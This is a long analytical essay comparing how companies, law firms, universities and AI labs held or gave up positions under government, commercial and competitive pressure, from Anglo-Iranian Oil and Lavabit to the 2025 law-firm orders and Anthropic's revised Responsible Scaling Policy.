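Musk's wealth could not get X back into Brazil. The country was one of X's largest markets, with 22 million users before the ban, according to Fortune (2024). Many of them moved to Threads and Bluesky. Neither had attracted a comparable audience, but the longer the ban lasted, the more time those users had to settle in, and cash reserves could not protect X from losing them.

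Moraes also froze the Brazilian bank accounts of Starlink, a satellite internet provider owned by Musk's SpaceX, to cover X's fines. In September he transferred R$18.35 million from the frozen accounts of X and Starlink to the treasury, according to JURIST's *Brazil justice unblocks X and Starlink bank accounts* (2024). Because X had a wealthy owner, the court had more assets to seize and a second company to threaten. This fits the view that money makes a company easier to pressure.

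Brazil gave up relatively little by waiting. The ban annoyed millions of people, but it also blocked the accounts that Moraes objected to, because it covered all of X. X was defying the court but didn't provide a service that the court needed, so it lacked the leverage that Anthropic had while the Pentagon relied on Claude.

Musk's record may also have weakened his refusal. X had restricted posts in Turkey before its 2023 election, and in early 2024 it blocked accounts in India, saying it disagreed with the government's orders but would obey them. A judge who looked at these cases could reasonably expect Musk to give in eventually. Moraes's colleagues on the court repeatedly upheld his rulings, so Musk could not expect another judge to protect him, as Lin protected Anthropic from Hegseth's boycott. Luca Belli, a Brazilian law professor, told the Financial Times that the dispute "really boils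 down to sovereignty," according to Macao News.

### Google and Lavabit close a service

Google started a censored Chinese search engine in 2006. In January 2010 it announced that hackers in China had attacked it and tried to read the email of human rights activists. It also said it would no longer censor results. The Chinese government insisted that censorship was a legal requirement. Ten weeks after the announcement, Google began sending its mainland users to an uncensored site in Hong Kong, which China could block.

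Google could easily afford to lose its business in China. It had about $24 billion in cash and almost $24 billion in yearly revenue, and analysts thought only 1 or 2% of that revenue came from China. Baidu, a Chinese company, already had most of the country's search market, so China didn't need Google enough to compromise either.

After leaving China, Google began developing another censored search engine for the country, which the news site The Intercept revealed in 2018. Employees protested, as they had over Project Maven a few months earlier, and Google said in 2019 that it had ended work on the search engine.

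Lavabit was a secure email service with about 400,000 users, which Ladar Levison ran from Texas. In June 2013 the FBI obtained an order for data about one user, widely understood to be Snowden. A court later ordered Levison to hand over the encryption keys that protected every customer's messages, and he delivered them on eleven pages in type almost too small to read. The judge fined him $5,000 a day until he supplied the keys in usable form. Levison did so after two days and shut the company down on 8 August.

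Levison had almost no money compared with Yahoo, but he went further in resisting the government. He had to surrender the keys, but he closed Lavabit so that there would be no new messages for the FBI to read with them. Yahoo's managers could hardly have closed a company with more than 14,000 employees and thousands of shareholders. Levison had far less to protect, which fits the view that growth and outside money make it harder to refuse.

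An appeals court upheld the penalty against him in 2014. When the government tried to compel Apple two years later, it cited that ruling.

### Qwest and a request without a court order

Joseph Nacchio, who ran the phone company Qwest, said the NSA asked him at a meeting on 27 February 2001 to join a surveillance program. He thought the request was illegal and turned it down, according to the account quoted by emptywheel (2014). After the 11 September attacks, the NSA asked phone companies for customers' calling records without a court order. Other large carriers cooperated, but Qwest again refused, and newspapers later reported that talks went on until 2004.

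Qwest owed about $25 billion, lost roughly $4 billion in 2001 and came close to bankruptcy the next year. It also hoped for government contracts, which the NSA could influence. If runway or revenue at risk determined which companies gave in, Qwest should have been among the first.

Qwest had two advantages over Yahoo. No court had ordered it to help the NSA, so it could legally refuse, and cooperating might have been illegal. The NSA also had less reason to fight Qwest because it could collect a great deal from the other carriers.

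Nacchio said the NSA punished Qwest by withholding contracts worth hundreds of millions of dollars. He made this claim while defending himself against insider trading charges, and a jury convicted him in 2007. The NSA's side of the story is still classified. His account of the February meeting deserves some caution for the same reasons.

### Anglo-Iranian Oil and the help of a stronger state

The oldest case, Iran's nationalization of the Anglo-Iranian Oil Company (later BP), also involved by far the most force. The company produced all of Iran's oil under a concession due to run until 1993. In 1950 it paid the British government about three times as much in tax as it paid Iran in royalties. Iran's parliament voted to nationalize the industry in March 1951. The new prime minister, Mohammad Mossadegh, took over the company's wells and its refinery at Abadan, the largest in the world, and the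 last British staff left in October.

The company had spent decades building things it couldn't take with it, so its position was an extreme example of Vernon's obsolescing bargain. But it was also rich and had large shares in the oil fields of Kuwait and Iraq, where it quickly raised production. Iran had no comparable substitute. The other big oil companies refused to buy Iranian oil, Britain threatened legal action against anyone who did, and in 1952 British authorities in Aden detained a tanker carrying some. Iran's oil output fell by more than 90%.

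At this point the company seemed to be outlasting the state. But it had powerful help, because the British government owned most of its shares. In August 1953 British and American intelligence agencies helped overthrow Mossadegh. The next year a new Iranian government let a group of foreign companies run the industry and keep half the profits. Anglo-Iranian received compensation and a 40% share of the group, but it never got its monopoly back.

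A company can therefore outlast a government if a stronger government is on its side. A US lab in a dispute with the Pentagon has no such ally. The Iranian case is also the best argument that companies *shouldn't* be able to outlast states. Mossadegh had come to power through parliament, and nationalization was very popular, yet a foreign company's refusal to accept it contributed to his overthrow.

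### Which explanation fits best

| Company and demand | Money | Exposed revenue | The state's alternative | Legal force | Length | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anglo-Iranian, 1951–54: give up its concession | Rich, with state backing | Its largest source of oil | Poor, because other companies joined a boycott | Nationalization law | 3½ years | Lost its monopoly, returned with 40% |
| Qwest, 2001: help with surveillance | Close to bankruptcy | Hoped-for government contracts | Other carriers | None | About 3 years | Refused |
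| Yahoo, 2007–08: help with surveillance | $2.8 billion in cash | Everything, if the fine had applied | None for Yahoo's users | Court order that the court refused to suspend | 6 months | Complied |
| Google, 2010: censor search results | $24 billion in cash | 1–2% | Baidu | Chinese censorship law | 10 weeks | Refused and left |
| Lavabit, 2013: hand over its keys | Very little | The whole company | None | Court order and a daily fine | 2 months | Complied, then closed |
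| Apple, 2016: unlock a phone | $216 billion in cash | Very little | An outside vendor | Court order still in dispute | 6 weeks | Refused until the FBI withdrew |
| X, 2024: block accounts | In debt, with a very rich owner | All Brazilian sales, and Starlink's | Blocking X | Supreme Court orders and a ban | 6 months, including a 39-day ban | Complied |

Cash reserves don't explain these outcomes well. Only Qwest and Apple kept refusing and also kept their business in the country, and Qwest was financially weak while Apple was rich. Yahoo complied even though it had billions in cash.

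Legal force best explains how these standoffs ended. Qwest faced no order, and Apple could keep refusing while a judge considered its objections. The other five companies faced a law or an order that the state could enforce immediately. Each obeyed, left or lost its property, even though some had excellent lawyers and a lot of money.

Exposed revenue also fits these cases fairly well, since Google and Apple had little at risk and both refused. But how much revenue is exposed depends partly on the law. Yahoo had almost none exposed until the government asked for a fine that could have taken everything the company had, and Brazil could cut off X's local sales only because its courts had the power to ban the company.

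A company that nobody can replace has the strong position described in the bargaining view only if it is free to withhold its product. Anglo-Iranian had that freedom when it kept its tankers and customers away from Iran. Once a court can order a company to supply its product, the state's need for that product becomes a reason to compel it. The government pressed Yahoo and Lavabit so hard because only they could provide what it wanted.

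By this standard, Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon is closer to Apple's than to Yahoo's. Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act but never did, so no law has required Anthropic to provide Claude without its two bans. The June export controls are the measure officials took that most resembles what happened to Yahoo and X, because Anthropic obeyed them despite having plenty of cash.

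Seven hand-picked cases are very weak evidence, even if they fit a pattern perfectly. Suppose two of the seven companies share a trait that has nothing to do with the outcome. There are 21 possible pairs, so the trait has a 1 in 21 chance of matching the two that kept everything. With five unrelated traits like this, the chance that at least one matches is about 22%. Sorting the companies into categories also takes judgment. Apple, for example, received a court order and counts as free to refuse only because the FBI withdrew before the judge ruled.

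The demands also differ. A government that wants one phone unlocked can stop once somebody unlocks it, unlike a government that wants to establish its authority over all suppliers. Qwest, which hoped for government contracts, was the only earlier company whose government was partly a customer, as Anthropic's was.

### The companies that give in quietly

Famous standoffs also leave out disputes that were settled at the threat stage, a deeper problem that researchers first studied in economic sanctions. Most early studies looked only at sanctions that governments had imposed, and many concluded that sanctions seldom work. Drezner (2003), in *The Hidden Hand of Economic Coercion*, pointed out that both sides usually do better if they settle before sanctions begin. A country that expects to lose will therefore tend to give in when threatened, so the remaining cases are mostly those where the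 target thought it could resist. Using data that included threats, he found that many disputes ended before any sanctions were imposed, and that these produced significantly larger concessions than those where sanctions were imposed.

The same thing probably happens to companies. Suppose 100 of them receive a demand, 80 comply quietly, and 10 of the other 20 win a public fight. A newspaper reader will think companies win half the time, when only one in ten did.

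PRISM is a real example. After Yahoo lost, the government got the court's permission to show other technology companies documents from the case to persuade them to comply, according to ABA Journal's *US threatened $250K daily fine*. Google, Facebook, Apple and AOL eventually did, The Washington Post reported, and Microsoft had joined before the ruling. Most of these companies had ample money for a long court case. Even Apple, which later defied the FBI over one phone, joined this much larger surveillance program once the courts had approved it.

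Selection can also make money look less important than it is. Imagine four equally large groups of companies:

| Company | Response to the demand | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| Rich, with a strong legal case | Fights | 80% |
| Rich, with a weak legal case | Fights | 50% |
| Poor, with a strong legal case | Fights | 50% |
| Poor, with a weak legal case | Gives in quietly | – |

Looking only at companies that fight understates how much money helps. Among those companies, the rich win 65% of the time and the poor 50%, a gap of 15 points. But half of the poor companies never fight, so only 25% of all poor companies hold out, and the gap grows to 40 points. Qwest, a famous example of a nearly bankrupt company that refused the government, may be misleading in the same way because it had an unusually good legal reason to refuse. Other companies as short of money, but with weaker legal reasons,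 may have agreed without anyone finding out.

Selection bias can also make companies look less able to refuse than they are. A government that expects to lose has reason not to make the demand, or to drop it after a private conversation, so the company never appears on the list of successful refusals.

Accounts of the Pentagon's dealings with AI companies have the same gap. Anthropic's refusal is documented in thousands of pages of court filings, while Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon accepted similar terms without a public standoff. One of those three may have begun negotiations with a limit it considered absolute and given it up after a few meetings, but outsiders could not tell it from a company that never objected.

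## How law firms and universities responded to federal pressure in 2025

The seven standoffs above took place in different decades and under different laws, so it is hard to isolate the effect of money. In 2025 the Trump administration put pressure on more than a dozen large law firms and several leading universities within a few months. These institutions all faced the same government and could go to the same courts, yet some fought and others settled.

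The administration objected mainly to clients the law firms had represented and lawyers they had employed, and it wanted free legal work and changes to their diversity policies. Most of the firms weren't defending anything like a red line, but each had to judge whether it could survive a long dispute, and some of the richest decided that they couldn't.

### What the orders threatened

Trump signed executive orders against five firms: Perkins Coie, Paul Weiss, Jenner & Block, WilmerHale and Susman Godfrey. Covington & Burling received a narrower memorandum. According to the Washington Examiner's *Court allows DOJ to proceed with appeal over law firm executive orders*, the orders that reached the courts restricted the firms' access to federal buildings and officials and suspended their lawyers' security clearances. They also required government contractors to disclose whether they had hired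 the firms.

The disclosure rule pressured the firms through their clients, much as Hegseth later tried to pressure Anthropic through military contractors. A company that depends on federal contracts might well change lawyers rather than report employing a firm the president dislikes. Jenner & Block told the court that more than 40% of its revenue came from government contractors and related companies. WilmerHale said 21 of its 25 largest clients had federal contracts.

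| Response | Firms | Free legal work promised |
|---|---|---|
| Sued | Perkins Coie, Jenner & Block, WilmerHale, Susman Godfrey | None |
| Settled after an order | Paul Weiss | $40 million |
| Settled before any order | Kirkland & Ellis, Latham & Watkins, Simpson Thacher, A&O Shearman | $125 million each |
| Settled before any order | Skadden, Milbank, Willkie Farr, Cadwalader | $100 million each |
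| Neither sued nor settled | Covington & Burling | None |

Four of the five firms that received an order sued, while eight of the nine that settled never received one. Settling early can help a firm avoid an order, but a firm has less to gain from settling once an order has frightened its clients. Trump may also have aimed his orders at firms that were unusually willing to oppose him. Most of the concessions came when an order was still only a threat, as they do with companies that give in quietly.

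Neither exposed revenue nor size explains well which firms sued. Jenner & Block and WilmerHale both had a great deal of exposed revenue, and both sued. WilmerHale is also large, with about 1,200 lawyers, according to the US District Court for the District of Columbia (2025).

### Why rich firms had little endurance

Lat noted in *Trump Executive Orders Expose—And Exploit—Biglaw Vulnerability* that the 100 largest American law firms had combined revenue of $158 billion in 2024. Kirkland alone took in $8.8 billion and earned $9.25 million for each partner who shares in its profits, so it could easily have paid for a lawsuit. Its promise of $125 million in free work came to about 1.4% of one year's revenue.

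However, an institution's endurance depends on how much it can spend during a dispute without losing the people or income it relies on, not just on its wealth. A law firm's income depends on partners who can leave for a competitor and take their clients, so even a very profitable firm may have almost no endurance.

Suppose a firm has 100 partners who each bring in $10 million a year. The firm spends $400 million a year on offices and junior lawyers, which it can't cut quickly. The partners split these costs equally, so each earns $6 million. A rival would pay any of them $5 million. If *n* partners remain and each brings in *b*, each earns *b* − $400 million/*n*. They stay as long as that is at least $5 million.

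| Fall in each partner's billings | Firm's yearly profit if everyone stays | Departures it can survive |
|---|---|---|
| None | $600 million | 20 |
| 5% | $550 million | 11 |
| 10% | $500 million | 0 |

If 21 partners leave the healthy firm, the other 79 each earn less than $5 million and would do better to leave too. A government could bring the firm to that point by scaring away a tenth of its business, even though the firm would still be making $500 million a year.

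John Morley, a law professor at Yale, compares this process to a bank run. In *Why Law Firms Collapse*, he writes that firms such as Dewey & LeBoeuf went from apparent health to liquidation within months or even days, and that almost no large firm has survived bankruptcy. According to the Harvard Law School Center on the Legal Profession's *Why Law Firms Collapse*, partners who stay too long may owe money when the firm dissolves, so each has a reason to leave early. A run can start even if the collapse will leave the partners worse off (Morley, 2019).

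Law firms can't easily save for such an emergency. TalksOnLaw's *Why Law Firms Implode* summarizes Morley's explanation that the partners own the firm, and one about to retire gains nothing by leaving profits in it to protect those who remain. Professional rules also prohibit the firm from making partners promise not to join a competitor.

### Why Paul Weiss settled in six days

Paul Weiss received its executive order late on 14 March 2025 and announced its settlement on 20 March. *Brad Karp's Email To Paul Weiss About Its Deal* (Lat, 2025) reproduces in full the email in which Karp, the firm's chairman, explained the decision to staff. Karp wrote that the firm had prepared a lawsuit, but clients said they couldn't stay even though they wanted to. He also wrote that other firms were recruiting its lawyers and approaching its clients instead of helping. He thought Paul Weiss would very probably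 not survive a long dispute.

Brad Karp, the chair of Paul Weiss, didn't expect to lose in court. A judge had temporarily blocked much of the order against Perkins Coie on 12 March, two days before Trump issued the one against Paul Weiss. But Karp thought clients would still see the firm as unwelcome in Washington: "We could prevent the executive order from taking effect, but we couldn't erase it." Judge Lin later had a similar worry about Hegseth's boycott.

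The settlement also required little of Paul Weiss. The firm promised $10 million a year in free legal work for four years, in areas where it was already active, and it was doing more than $130 million of such work annually. Karp had reason to exaggerate the danger because he was defending an unpopular decision. Still, a firm that saw even a small chance of collapse might have accepted those terms to avoid it.

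Paul Weiss's choice of business made the danger greater, because partners who had joined for the money could leave for better pay elsewhere. Scheiber (2025), in *Why Big Law Firms Aren't Standing Together Against Trump's Assault*, describes how the firm, once known mainly for litigation, spent more than a decade hiring partners who advise on mergers and other deals. Its profit per partner nearly doubled after inflation between 2007 and 2024, to more than $7.5 million.

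Scheiber found that firms that lean heavily on litigation tended to fight, while those that rely more on deals generally settled. He also cited figures from Macrae, a recruiting company, for the 100 highest-grossing firms, which show that about 5,700 deal-making partners had changed firms since 2018, compared with about 2,600 litigators. These are totals rather than rates, so part of the difference may reflect how many partners do each kind of work.

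Even if practice mix did affect the choice, partner mobility may not be the reason. Mergers often need approval from several federal agencies, so deal-making clients have a reason to avoid a firm in trouble with the government. Litigators regularly oppose the government and may be less afraid of it. Scheiber mentions all three explanations, but 13 firms are too few to tell them apart. The division between litigation and deal-making firms is also rough, since Jenner & Block told him it did a lot of deal work as well.

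The firms might have worried less if they had expected others to refuse with them. Hundreds of firms signed briefs supporting those that sued, but only 16 of the 200 largest had done so by May, according to *Student Amicus Brief Signals Recruitment Troubles for Firms Making Deals With Trump* (2025).

### What fighting and settling cost

The four firms that sued won quickly and completely in the trial courts. In June 2025, the US District Court for the District of Columbia ruled for Susman Godfrey and noted that every court to rule on one of the orders had permanently blocked it in full (*Susman Godfrey LLP v. Executive Office of the President*, 2025). All four firms also raised their profits per partner that year, according to *Big Law Firms Who Surrendered to Trump's Demands Ended up Losing*, an opinion column in Bloomberg Government.

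This suggests that firms overestimated the danger. The dispute-resolution blog Indisputably argues that the alternatives to settling turned out to be stronger than some had believed, because the courts enforced the Constitution and resisting helped a firm's reputation. Karp may still have been right about Paul Weiss, whose deal-making partners might have left before an injunction could reassure them.

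The harm from settling took longer to appear. Strom (2026) reported in *Paul Weiss Deal With Trump Haunts Industry One Year Later* that more than 260 lawyers left Paul Weiss in the year after it settled, 70% more than in the year before, and that its hiring fell by about a quarter. One of the departing lawyers, the former federal prosecutor Damian Williams, went to Jenner & Block and praised its willingness to fight. Microsoft moved a case from Simpson Thacher, which had also settled, to Jenner & Block, according to Best Law Firms' *Law Firms Grapple With the 'Trump Effect'*.

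The effect on staff across the industry is much less clear. In *Trump Deals For Biglaw Are A Data Point—But Not Destiny*, Lat used figures from the data company SurePoint to compare the number of lawyers at 14 firms in March and September 2025. The nine firms that settled shrank by 4.9% on average, and the five that did not settle shrank by 2.8%. Both groups shrank more than the top 100 firms as a whole, which lost 1.7%.

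Cadwalader, which lost 11% of its lawyers, and A&O Shearman, which lost 10%, account for most of the gap. A&O Shearman had announced before Trump's election that it would cut partners after a merger. If SurePoint's figures are simple averages, the other seven settling firms shrank by an average of only about 3.3%. The only two firms that grew, Milbank and Simpson Thacher, had settled. Lat also warned that partners often wait for year-end payments before leaving, so six months may be too short to judge.

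The firms that settled could have trouble recruiting later. About 30% of the students who signed a brief supporting the firms that sued came from the 14 highest-ranked law schools, where large firms do much of their hiring. But David McGowan, a law professor, told Strom that the settling firms would probably fill their places anyway, because students have debts and the firms pay well.

The difference in timing helps explain why leaders settle even if refusing might do less damage in the end. Paul Weiss expected clients to leave within days, while most of the departures over its settlement came months later. In terms of the earlier formula, a firm that might not survive *D* may settle even if *K* would be larger.

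### Whether the settlements ended the pressure

Trump revoked the order against Paul Weiss, and none of the other firms that settled received an order. But Strom reported in March 2026 that Trump had also stopped targeting new firms after the courts ruled against him. The four lawsuits may therefore have been enough to protect every firm without the settlements.

The settlements also did little to bind Trump. The deals were unwritten and left the firms open to further demands, according to Best Law Firms' *Trump's Campaign Against Big Law Isn't Over*. Democrats in Congress sent the firms letters asking for details. The administration also seems to have gained less than the announced sums suggest. A lawyer at the Oversight Project, a conservative group that sought free work from the settling firms, said the orders had little effect (Bloomberg Government's *Trump Rattles Top Law Firms Before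 Bowing Out of Court Fight*).

The pressure did change what large firms were willing to do. They represented plaintiffs in 15% of the lawsuits against Trump's executive orders between January and mid-September 2025, compared with about 75% in the same part of his first term, according to Washington Post figures in Bloomberg Government's *Big Law Is Standing Down When It Comes to Standing Up* (2025). A government can lose every case and still persuade most of an industry to avoid opposing it. (There were exceptions even among firms that settled. Milbank's partners have fought the administration over tariffs and over cities that limit cooperation with immigration officials.)

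The firms that sued were still in litigation in 2026. On 2 March, the Justice Department told the D.C. Circuit that it would drop its appeals, then changed its mind in less than a day, according to the International Bar Association's *US presidency*. The court let the appeals proceed and heard the case on 14 May. Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Makes Little Headway in Push to Revive Trump Law Firm Orders* (2026) reports that the government focused on security clearances. Judges usually defer to the president on clearances, so that part of the orders has the best chance of surviving. The Knight Institute lists a related case about one lawyer's clearance, argued the same day, as awaiting a decision.

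### Harvard and Columbia

A university invests its endowment, a pool of donated money, and lives partly on the income. Unlike a law firm's partners, this money can't leave for a competitor. Harvard's endowment was $53.2 billion in June 2024 and Columbia's was $14.8 billion, so if larger reserves help an institution resist pressure, Harvard should have been far better able to do so. Harvard did fight while Columbia settled, but their finances explain less of the difference than these totals suggest.

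| | Harvard | Columbia |
|---|---|---|
| Endowment, June 2024 | $53.2 billion | $14.8 billion |
| Yearly operating revenue | $6.5 billion | $6.6 billion |
| Yearly federal research money | $686 million (11% of revenue) | About $1.3 billion (20%) |
| First large cut | $2.2 billion in multi-year grants | $400 million in grants |
| Outcome | Sued and won in the trial court | Agreed to pay $221 million |

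Harvard can't use most of its endowment in an emergency. Donors have restricted about four-fifths of it to particular purposes, such as a professorship or scholarships, which leaves roughly $10 billion unrestricted. The university had put about 70% of the endowment into private equity and hedge funds, which it can't sell quickly without accepting a lower price. The endowment's yearly payout of $2.4 billion was already covering more than a third of Harvard's budget.

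Spending the unrestricted part of an endowment also reduces a university's future income. If Harvard replaced its federal research money for four years, it would use up about $2.7 billion and, at a 5% payout rate, have about $137 million less to spend every year afterward. Even so, $10 billion would cover the lost money for more than 14 years. Columbia faces similar limits, with a much smaller endowment and nearly twice as much federal money to replace.

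In April 2025, Harvard issued $750 million in bonds instead of selling investments in a hurry. This was enough to replace its federal research money for about 13 months. Even endowment money that a university can't spend helps it borrow, because lenders trust a borrower with $53 billion.

The Trump administration cancelled $400 million of Columbia's grants on 7 March 2025, citing the university's handling of antisemitism. Two weeks later Columbia accepted most of the government's demands, including new rules on protests and closer supervision of its Middle East studies department. The government still withheld the money and froze more. On 23 July, Columbia agreed to pay $200 million over three years and another $21 million to settle claims by Jewish employees. The government then restored most of the grants.

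Harvard received much broader demands in April, covering its governance, hiring and admissions. Its president, Alan Garber, replied that the university would "not surrender its independence or relinquish its constitutional rights." The government froze $2.2 billion in grants within hours. Harvard sued a week later, and on 3 September Judge Allison Burroughs ruled that the freeze was unlawful retaliation.

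Columbia settled 138 days after its first funding cut, compared with the 142 days between Harvard's funding freeze and the ruling in its case. Columbia spent that time negotiating and settled without a ruling. If it had lost all its federal research money on the first day, the loss over 138 days would have been about $490 million, or 3% of its endowment.

Columbia had a financial reason to settle in July. It had not yet sued, and another four and a half months without the federal money while a lawsuit proceeded could have cost it about $490 million, more than twice the settlement. It might also have lost the case. The financial reason to settle would have been weaker if Columbia had sued in March, because a ruling might then have arrived by the summer.

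Cornell and Northwestern, each with an endowment of more than $10 billion, also settled after waiting without suing over their own frozen grants. In November 2025 they agreed to commit $60 million and $75 million, respectively. As with the law firms, reserves seem to have helped most when they kept an institution running until a court could rule. Harvard's decision to sue may also have depended on how extreme the government's demands were, since Columbia never faced the full list that Harvard received in April.

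Harvard's victory did not end the pressure either. The government appealed Burroughs's ruling in December 2025. In February 2026 Trump demanded $1 billion from the university, and the Justice Department sued it for admissions records. Harvard had already run a deficit of $113 million in the financial year that ended in June 2025, although gifts for immediate use rose to a record $629 million.

In July 2025 Congress targeted endowments themselves by raising the tax on investment income from 1.4% to 8% for the universities with the most money per student. Harvard expected the tax to cost it about $300 million a year, nearly half of what it receives in federal research money, and winning its case about the grants did not block the tax. Officials had also tried to bar Harvard from enrolling foreign students, who make up about a quarter of its students. Courts blocked those attempts, but no endowment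 could have replaced the students if the attempts had succeeded.

### What applies to AI labs

Like a law firm, an AI lab should worry that many of its customers can leave at short notice and that its researchers can join a competitor as easily as a partner can change firms. California, where Anthropic and OpenAI are based, doesn't enforce most noncompete agreements.

But a lab is much less likely than a law firm to collapse in a run. Morley thinks a law firm could resist a run if investors owned it, and investors own much of every leading lab and can't withdraw their money. A lab also keeps its models and computing contracts when people leave, while a law firm that loses its partners has almost nothing left to sell.

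Staff who can easily leave can make a law firm more likely to settle and an AI lab more likely to hold its red line, because the two groups may want opposite things. The partners Paul Weiss most feared losing wanted a truce with the government, while the employees who organized over military AI at Google and OpenAI wanted their companies to refuse.

Harvard's accounts suggest that outsiders judging how long a lab could hold out should count only the money it is free to spend. No donors restrict Anthropic's cash, but its computing commitments far exceed it. Unless its customers keep paying, a lab with $100 billion in the bank and $90 billion of bills due this year is in a weaker position than one with $30 billion and no such bills.

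The law firms' victories are a poor guide to a lab's chances in court. Trump's orders openly punished the firms for their clients and causes. Bates (2025), in *Jenner & Block LLP v. U.S. Department of Justice*, wrote that the order against Jenner & Block "makes no bones about why it chose its target." The D.C. Circuit accepted the Pentagon's national security argument for excluding Anthropic, even though Lin had found retaliation. A lab that sells to the military is likely to face that argument in any similar dispute, whereas in the law firms' cases it mattered mainly to their security clearances.

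## Red lines under pressure from customers, owners and competitors

Few labs will receive an ultimatum like Hegseth's, but every lab has to satisfy owners, retain customers and keep up with competitors. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have each weakened an important promise about AI, although no government had publicly threatened to punish them for keeping it. If labs break more promises because of commercial pressure than because of government threats, a lab's behavior in a standoff with a government is a poor guide to how long it will keep its red lines.

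### DeepMind's conditions for its sale to Google

Google bought the London lab DeepMind in January 2014 for $600 million, according to *DeepMind and Google*. DeepMind had almost no revenue, but several companies wanted its researchers, so it could set conditions. Its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, later said the terms prohibited any military or intelligence use of DeepMind's technology. Google also agreed to create an ethics board.

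The founders then depended on Google to keep its word. A subsidiary can hardly sue its parent, and Google never named the members of the ethics board. The companies didn't publish the agreement either, so outsiders can't tell how long the ban was supposed to last or whether it covered technology DeepMind developed with the rest of Google.

Hassabis and his co-founder Mustafa Suleyman tried to regain DeepMind's independence from Google. They persuaded the investor Reid Hoffman to pledge $1 billion to the effort, and lawyers and bankers spent three years pressing Google to agree, according to Axios' *How Google DeepMind is winning the AI financing race* (2026), which cites Hassabis's biographer Sebastian Mallaby. DeepMind lost £477 million (about $610 million) in 2019, so the pledge would have covered roughly 20 months of losses at that rate. The money might have run out sooner if the split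 had cut off DeepMind's income, nearly all of which came from other parts of Google's parent company, Alphabet.

The talks failed in 2021. The Verge, summarizing a Wall Street Journal report, wrote that an ethics board made up mostly of senior Google executives would oversee DeepMind's future work. DeepMind replied that it had "operational autonomy and Alphabet's full support."

Two years later Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI team, and the combined lab now builds Gemini. Google's classified deal of April 2026 therefore let the Pentagon use Google DeepMind's best-known product for any lawful government purpose. *Demis Hassabis on the new coming age* calls this "a cautionary tale," because Hassabis had sold the company on condition that something like it would not happen. Alex Turner, who had campaigned against the deal from inside the lab, wrote in *Why I left Google DeepMind*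 that he wanted the lab's ethics commitments "to hold under pressure." Google may not have broken the letter of the 2014 agreement, but Hassabis's condition evidently didn't prevent the deal.

### Google's pledge on weapons

In June 2018, after staff revolted over Project Maven, Google publicly promised not to pursue weapons, other technologies mainly intended to injure people, or surveillance that violated "internationally accepted norms."

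On 4 February 2025 Google removed these bans. In a blog post explaining the change, Hassabis and James Manyika, a senior Google executive, wrote that countries were competing for leadership in AI and that democracies should lead, with companies and governments working together. The new principles promised human oversight and respect for international law but no longer listed uses that Google would refuse. Eleven years earlier, Hassabis had demanded that Google make a promise much like the one it was now dropping.

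Google didn't need the money. On the same day, Alphabet reported a $100 billion profit for 2024 and held about $96 billion in cash and securities. The Pentagon's main cloud contract is worth at most $9 billion over several years, and Google shares it with Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle. Even the whole contract would have added less than 1% a year to Alphabet's $350 billion revenue.

Google was in no danger of running out of money, so a shortage of it can't explain why the company dropped the pledge. Its leaders may have sincerely changed their minds about military work, or they may have worried about falling behind competitors that were already doing it. A government that had looked only at Google's finances would have expected the pledge to last.

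### OpenAI's ban on military use

Until January 2024, OpenAI's usage policy listed "military and warfare" and "weapons development" among its prohibited uses. On 10 January the company removed "military and warfare", but it still prohibited customers from using its models to harm people or to develop or use weapons. The Intercept reported the edit two days later.

OpenAI said it wanted rules that were easier to remember and apply. It also said that some national security work fitted its mission, such as the cybersecurity tools it was developing with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. The company had revenue of roughly $2 billion a year at the time and was losing money, but Microsoft had committed about $13 billion to it. Military contracts could have brought in only a small part of the money it needed.

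The reason is plausible, since a ban on all military use would prevent OpenAI from helping an army hospital protect its records. But the company kept expanding its military work. In December 2024 it announced a partnership with the defense company Anduril on systems to stop drones, and in June 2025 it won a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million. By February 2026 it was taking a limited part in a bid for drone software, Axios reported. OpenAI's technology would translate spoken commands into digital instructions but would not control drones or select targets. Two weeks later the company agreed to let the military use its technology for "all lawful purposes."

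An ultimatum would have given employees a clearer occasion to object than any of the earlier steps did. A rule against military customers is easy to check, but OpenAI replaced it with a rule against harming people, and whether a particular anti-drone system breaks that rule is open to argument. After the change, OpenAI could expand its military work considerably without visibly breaking a promise.

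### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, set stricter safety requirements for more dangerous models. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the policy's statement that this system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety work fell behind. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes the original policy as a commitment to pause development and deployment if Anthropic couldn't put adequate protections in place.

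From October 2024, Anthropic's policy allowed it to lower its requirements if a competitor was about to pass a danger threshold without equivalent protections.

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced the promise. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Of the industry recommendations, Anthropic writes that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally." The company now publishes safety goals and grades its own progress, but calls the goals "not hard commitments."

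Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the change:

- **Ambiguous tests:** Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer easily show that the risk was low. But the tests didn't prove that the risk was high either, which made it hard to persuade other companies or governments to act.
- **Little government action:** Federal policy had shifted toward competitiveness and growth.
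- **Requirements it couldn't meet alone:** The research organization RAND had described security against the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible," and thought that achieving it would probably require help from national security agencies.

Anthropic also argued that a pause by one developer could make the world less safe, because the developers with the weakest protections would then set the pace. It admitted that this situation had not yet arisen. In a separate statement, it mentioned "heightened competition," according to Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*.

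The company ended 2025 with $20.3 billion in cash and short-term investments, after an operating loss of $8.1 billion that year, according to *We must pay Google the difference* (Dina, 2026). It raised another $30 billion twelve days before the revision. At the 2025 rate of loss, the total would have lasted more than six years.

Anthropic published the revision on the day Hegseth gave Amodei his ultimatum. The timing was probably a coincidence, since a policy of this size takes months to write and the Pentagon's demand concerned two uses of Claude, not how Anthropic trains its models. Nobody was publicly threatening Anthropic over the promise it gave up in the revision. Two days later, it refused to give up two other promises despite the heaviest threat any lab had faced.

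Mowshowitz reported in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely thought it had broken its commitments. Some concluded that no lab's safety promises were worth anything.

The new policy contains one conditional promise, in which Anthropic says it will follow its own industry recommendations in some scenarios where it can be confident that the other relevant developers are doing the same. This resembles the strategy that sustained a joint refusal in the two-lab game, where each lab refused as long as the other did. Keeping such a promise requires a reliable way to check what competitors are doing, which labs don't yet have. The version Anthropic issued in July still had a section on these commitments.

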